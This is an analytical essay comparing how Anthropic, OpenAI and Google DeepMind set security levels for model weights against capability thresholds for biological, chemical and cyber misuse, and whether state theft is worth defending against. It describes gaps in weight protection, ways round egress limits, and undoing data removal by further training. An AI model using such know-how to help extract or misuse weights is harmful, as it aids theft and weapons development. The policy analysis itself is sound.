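A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use known types of weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic thinks a developer should then make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the weights. It asks for precautions against theft by opportunists, such as central control of outside applications and software updates.

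CB-2 covers new types of weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can replace the scarce experts a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, which would normally need one of perhaps a few hundred world-class specialists. Once a model reaches CB-2, its developer should be able to keep the weights from well-resourced and well-staffed attackers. Anthropic expects this to require roughly SL4 security, which is meant to withstand a state's standard operations.

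Anthropic asks for about the same security once a model can automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. This is the only threshold at which it explicitly includes attackers backed by "top-tier states". A government that stole such a model could use it to shift the balance of power without building a biological weapon, so DNA screening and export controls on precursors would do little to constrain that government.

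The policy does not mention DNA screening or precursor controls. Its definition of CB-2 describes scarce expertise as the primary barrier to novel weapons, which implies that a well-funded team could already get most of the materials. But Anthropic asks developers for an argument rather than a fixed list of controls, so a developer could still cite an outside barrier such as screening. Good screening would support the argument that theft adds little danger for a small team at CB-1, but would do very little to support it for a state at CB-2.

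Anthropic makes one allowance for the thief's situation by basing the necessary security on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible system of AI governance. At the threshold for automated research, developers or states inside such a system would not need to protect their weights from one another. A state could therefore earn trust by accepting outside supervision. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program after signing a treaty that banned it, so a signature without inspections would be poor grounds for lowering security.

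### Recommendations and promises

These standards are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting them alone. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace of AI development.

Anthropic's own plan for CB-2 is more modest. It would extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3, its current upper tier, to more dangerous uses of its models, study the most worrying routes to a weapon, and give policymakers proposals for early detection and response. ASL-3 does not cover theft by a state that specifically targets the company, so Anthropic could carry out this plan in full and still leave its weights exposed to some of the attackers against whom it recommends SL4.

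The recommendations become firmer promises in two situations, both involving a model past the automated AI research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can argue that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic promises to match their overall protection. Neither promise applies to a model that has crossed only CB-2.

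Anthropic has given two different reasons for leaving targeted state theft out of ASL-3, and neither relies on civilian chokepoints. The rules reproduced in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) excluded states that carry out targeted theft, along with about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, because further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". The rules did cover state campaigns that use broad, untargeted techniques. By February 2026, Anthropic's reason, given in its *Risk Report* (2026), was that defending against state attackers with novel methods would take security investments beyond what the company had achieved.

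In the same report, Anthropic considers what would happen if a thief made a copy without safeguards and a terrorist group then used it. It thinks this is unlikely, for reasons it has partly withheld from the public. One published reason is that the thief would have to make the model widely available without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. Anthropic might get a website or a rented server closed, but not a server that a hostile government protected.

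### The findings of 2026

Anthropic concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. A model reached that threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with experts, develop weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. In May Anthropic changed the test to whether a model could functionally substitute for scarce experts.

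In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk*. It still introduced protective measures for both thresholds. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold, The Next Web reports. Models that give significant uplift might well have met the old wording, in which case the SL4 recommendation would have applied.

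The revision also broadened the threshold in one respect. The old threshold required weapons far worse than COVID-19, while the new one includes weapons that would do about as much harm. A model that significantly helped with a weapon of that size would not have met the old threshold because the weapon was not severe enough, and it can still fall short of the new one because it does not replace an expert.

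The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts substitution for scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario but objects to considering only that route. His objection is especially relevant to state theft because a leading state may already employ the experts. A stolen model would then speed up their research without replacing them, and a test for replacement alone could miss the speedup.

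In September Anthropic again concluded that its newest model, Mythos 5.1, had not reached CB-2. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out that the company depends on tests that take a lot of human work. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from late May. gentic.news, a small secondary site, argues that such gaps in measurement push companies towards concluding that a model has not crossed a threshold. This bias is plausible, because a missing or outdated test cannot reveal a dangerous ability. Anthropic partly corrected for it by protecting Mythos 5 against both kinds of misuse anyway, but those measures do not make the weights safe from a state.

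A larger gap is that Anthropic's policy, as ai.rud.is points out, has no threshold for offensive cyber ability, although cyber concerns drove more of the changes in the August risk report than anything else. A model that was dangerous mainly because it could break into networks would therefore not trigger the SL4 recommendation.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model is "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It is "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to equipment and engineer or synthesise such a threat from start to finish without human help. OpenAI describes the danger at High as more frequent attacks by non-state actors. It requires security controls at both levels, but it lists types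 of control instead of adopting RAND's scale, so an outsider cannot easily tell which class of attacker the controls are meant to stop.

OpenAI's framework has a separate category for hacking, under which the company classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September 2026. This category covers an important use of stolen weights that Anthropic's policy leaves out.

Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. For weapons, it recommends security at about SL2 once a model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development and SL4 for one that can fully automate the work of any team of AI researchers at Google. Its weapons recommendation is lower than Anthropic's, which is SL4 at CB-2, but Google DeepMind's threshold concerns less capable weapon-makers.

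| Source and threshold | Whom the model would help | Weight protection |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, basic weapons | People without relevant expertise | Secure storage, though precursor and DNA controls might contain the risk |
| Karnofsky, advanced weapons | Moderately resourced state programs | Strong enough to resist state-backed theft |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Individuals and small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
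| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced teams | Roughly SL4 |
| Anthropic, automated research | Anyone, including groups backed by top-tier states | Roughly SL4 |
| OpenAI, High | Novices | Security controls with no RAND level |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or automated systems | Stricter controls with no RAND level |
| Google DeepMind, weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | About SL2 |
| Google DeepMind, fully automated AI research | Anyone who obtains the model | About SL4 |

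These frameworks describe who would benefit from the model more precisely than who would steal it, and the two can differ. Google DeepMind matches SL2 to the threat from poorly resourced weapon-makers, but SL2 does not keep out a state, which could use the stolen weights itself, or a crime syndicate, which could sell them on.

Outside barriers could still affect whether a model crosses a threshold. Google DeepMind's test depends on the harm expected in chosen scenarios, and a scenario could include a DNA company that refuses an order. If the scenario includes only a low-resourced attacker, the security level will partly reflect screening that a state could avoid.

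### The case for denying states the models

Andy Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programs from 2009 to 2014, wants state weapons researchers denied these models. In the 1990s he helped the United States secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons sites, so he has seen what a government can build behind civilian cover. His position makes sense if state programs have buildings, materials and legal protection but sometimes lack expertise.

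Denial would have to cover ordinary access as well as theft. Scientists with links to state institutions have already used Claude through resellers and disguised accounts, and better weight security would not have stopped them. In practice, an American company would also deny its models to foreign governments more than to its own. Anthropic offers versions without its usual classifiers to American officials with security clearances, on isolated government networks. Weber's aim concerns weapons work, which most of these officials don't do, but the arrangement shows that developers already decide which states to trust.

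His critics can reply that states have good reasons not to use such weapons, that the leading states would learn little from a model, and that they could get a similar one without stealing it. Developers can add that they cannot yet afford, or even build, the protection his argument would require.

### Would a government use what it stole?

Governments that could build weapons of mass destruction often hold back. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had chemical and biological weapons ready but did not use them against the American-led coalition, which had threatened severe retaliation. A contagious weapon could also spread to the attacker's own population. A government caught breaking weapons treaties could face sanctions or the threat of an attack, as Syria's did in 2013.

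Anthropic accepts much of this argument. Before a novel weapon could cause a catastrophe, a well-resourced program would have to try to develop it in breach of international agreements and succeed, and someone would have to use it or release it by accident. Anthropic considers each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely.

It still makes the threat a priority because the damage could be so large. Suppose each of the three steps had a one-in-ten chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, so that the chance of all three was one in 1,000. Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 reduced the world's economic output by $13.8 trillion. At those odds, an event of that size would have an expected cost of about $14 billion. The odds are invented, and only part of that cost would be due to the model, but the example shows why a low probability alone is not enough reason to dismiss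 the threat.

States are also less restrained about some uses than others. Iraq repeatedly used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens, neither of whom could threaten to retaliate as the United States could. Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, and the United States blamed North Korea for one at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017. Both were attempts to kill particular people, and a government can control that kind of attack far better than an epidemic. States also constantly hack one another to spy, so neither treaties nor fear that the weapon would hurt them too would stop them from using a stolen hacking model.

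A government can create danger by developing a weapon, even if it never intends to use it. The 1979 Sverdlovsk accident happened while the Soviet Union was at peace. Deterrence does little to prevent accidents, and it may also fail to stop an attack if the attacker expects the outbreak to look natural.

A developer can reasonably consider government restraint when it estimates how often governments would misuse stolen weights. But it should argue for a low estimate directly from how governments behave, because restraint does not make a chokepoint more effective against a government that has decided to misuse the weights.

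### Would a leading program learn anything?

Anthropic originally excluded targeted state theft because it believed the ASL-3 models would not help such attackers much. That was reasonable for a threshold about novices, since a state weapons laboratory already knows what an undergraduate would need a model to explain.

Evidence from early 2026 partly supports the same view. Specialists who tested Opus 4.6 for Anthropic found that it sped up their research and helped them cover more ground, especially in summarising papers and producing ideas. But it rarely produced original insights and was poor at identifying which ideas were worth pursuing. A program with good scientists would have saved some time but gained little new understanding.

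By August, Anthropic was no longer ruling out significant uplift to relevant threat actors. Excluding states because they would gain little therefore requires new evidence for each stronger model, and that evidence has to cover the version a thief could make from the weights. Anthropic removed some dangerous material from its training data, but it acknowledges that a sophisticated attacker with the weights might undo this by training the model further. A state could also add data from its own secret research, which outside testers could not include.

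The argument also applies only to leading programs. Karnofsky's state tripwire covers moderately resourced ones, whose scientists have more to learn. Some of the governments running these programs could not steal well-guarded weights themselves but might receive a copy from a government that could. In hacking or AI research, even a leading state could gain from a model that works around the clock, however good its own staff are.

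### Can a state get an equivalent model anyway?

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a state can download an equally good model in four months, stealing the weights gives it only a four-month lead. Distillation, which American security agencies warned about in September 2026, is another way to get a comparable model. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic repeated its accusations against Moonshot and DeepSeek that month.

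This argument is serious for slow work such as biological weapons development. A program that needs years in the laboratory loses little by waiting four months for a comparable open-weight model. If that model really is as useful for the work as the closed one, strong protection of the closed model mainly delays the program's start. The value of protecting any particular model also falls as open models catch up with it.

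But a general lag does not show that open models are equally good at dangerous biology. Estimates of the lag combine results from many tests, most of which have nothing to do with weapons. A developer that plans to publish weights can also remove dangerous material from the training data, although later training may restore some of the missing knowledge. A security team would need to compare the closed model with the best open ones on the specific ability that worries it before relying on the four-month estimate.

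Distillation has limits, because refusals and classifiers keep some of the most dangerous answers from the copier. General scientific ability may still carry over, so the copy can be useful to a weapons program even without those answers. A company can make copying harder by restricting access, as Anthropic does with its Mythos models. A thief who takes the weights gets the full model at once, including any abilities the developer has never offered to the public.

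Four months can matter a great deal in hacking. In the earlier patching example, a four-month lead left defenders only one month of useful searching, and a theft in the first two months would eliminate that month. A short open-weight lag therefore reduces the harm that theft can add, but it also leaves defenders less time to spare.

The lag depends partly on security. Widespread distillation may be helping open models keep up, and stolen weights would help them even more if a government passed the weights to its companies. A developer that relaxed its security because competitors were only four months behind might help them get closer.

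Anthropic's policy has a formal procedure for arguments of this kind, called marginal risk analysis. If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that others would pose similar risks anyway, it must discuss how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must explicitly approve the risk report. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Both companies have rules for taking competitors' models into account but none for giving credit to DNA screening or export controls.

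### Is state-level protection worth its cost?

Security against states takes money and specialist staff, and it slows researchers who need to work with the weights. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3 in May 2025, it had added more than 100 security controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks. Even so, Anthropic aimed to stop only attackers below the level of a targeted state operation. RAND's design for SL5 data centers suggests that SL5, the highest security level, is feasible for running finished models, but nobody has shown that a company could develop frontier models at a competitive speed under such restrictions.

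Anthropic uses an intermediate measure, egress bandwidth controls, to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A two-terabyte model would take about five and a half hours to copy at 100 megabytes per second, but 23 days at one megabyte per second, giving the company more time to notice and stop the transfer. A patient state might disguise the transfer or send an insider, so the limit works only alongside good monitoring and controls on staff. Limiting bandwidth costs far less than isolating the whole network, which Anthropic thinks may eventually be necessary.

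Protecting weights also has different drawbacks from restricting users. Anthropic worries that classifiers broad enough to block every step towards a novel weapon could hold back valuable life sciences research, and it is unsure whether they would benefit society overall. Protecting the weights does not stop a biologist from asking the model a question, so developers have a reason to treat theft separately when they weigh benefits against drawbacks.

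By Karnofsky's own standard, safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the benefits lost when a developer delays or restricts a model. A developer could apply this standard honestly and conclude that SL4 is not justified for a particular model, especially if it expects open models to match it soon. If the developer cannot achieve SL4, it can still keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them, or postpone training a more dangerous model. If it goes ahead without protection against state attackers, it accepts a risk of state theft that DNA screening hardly reduces.
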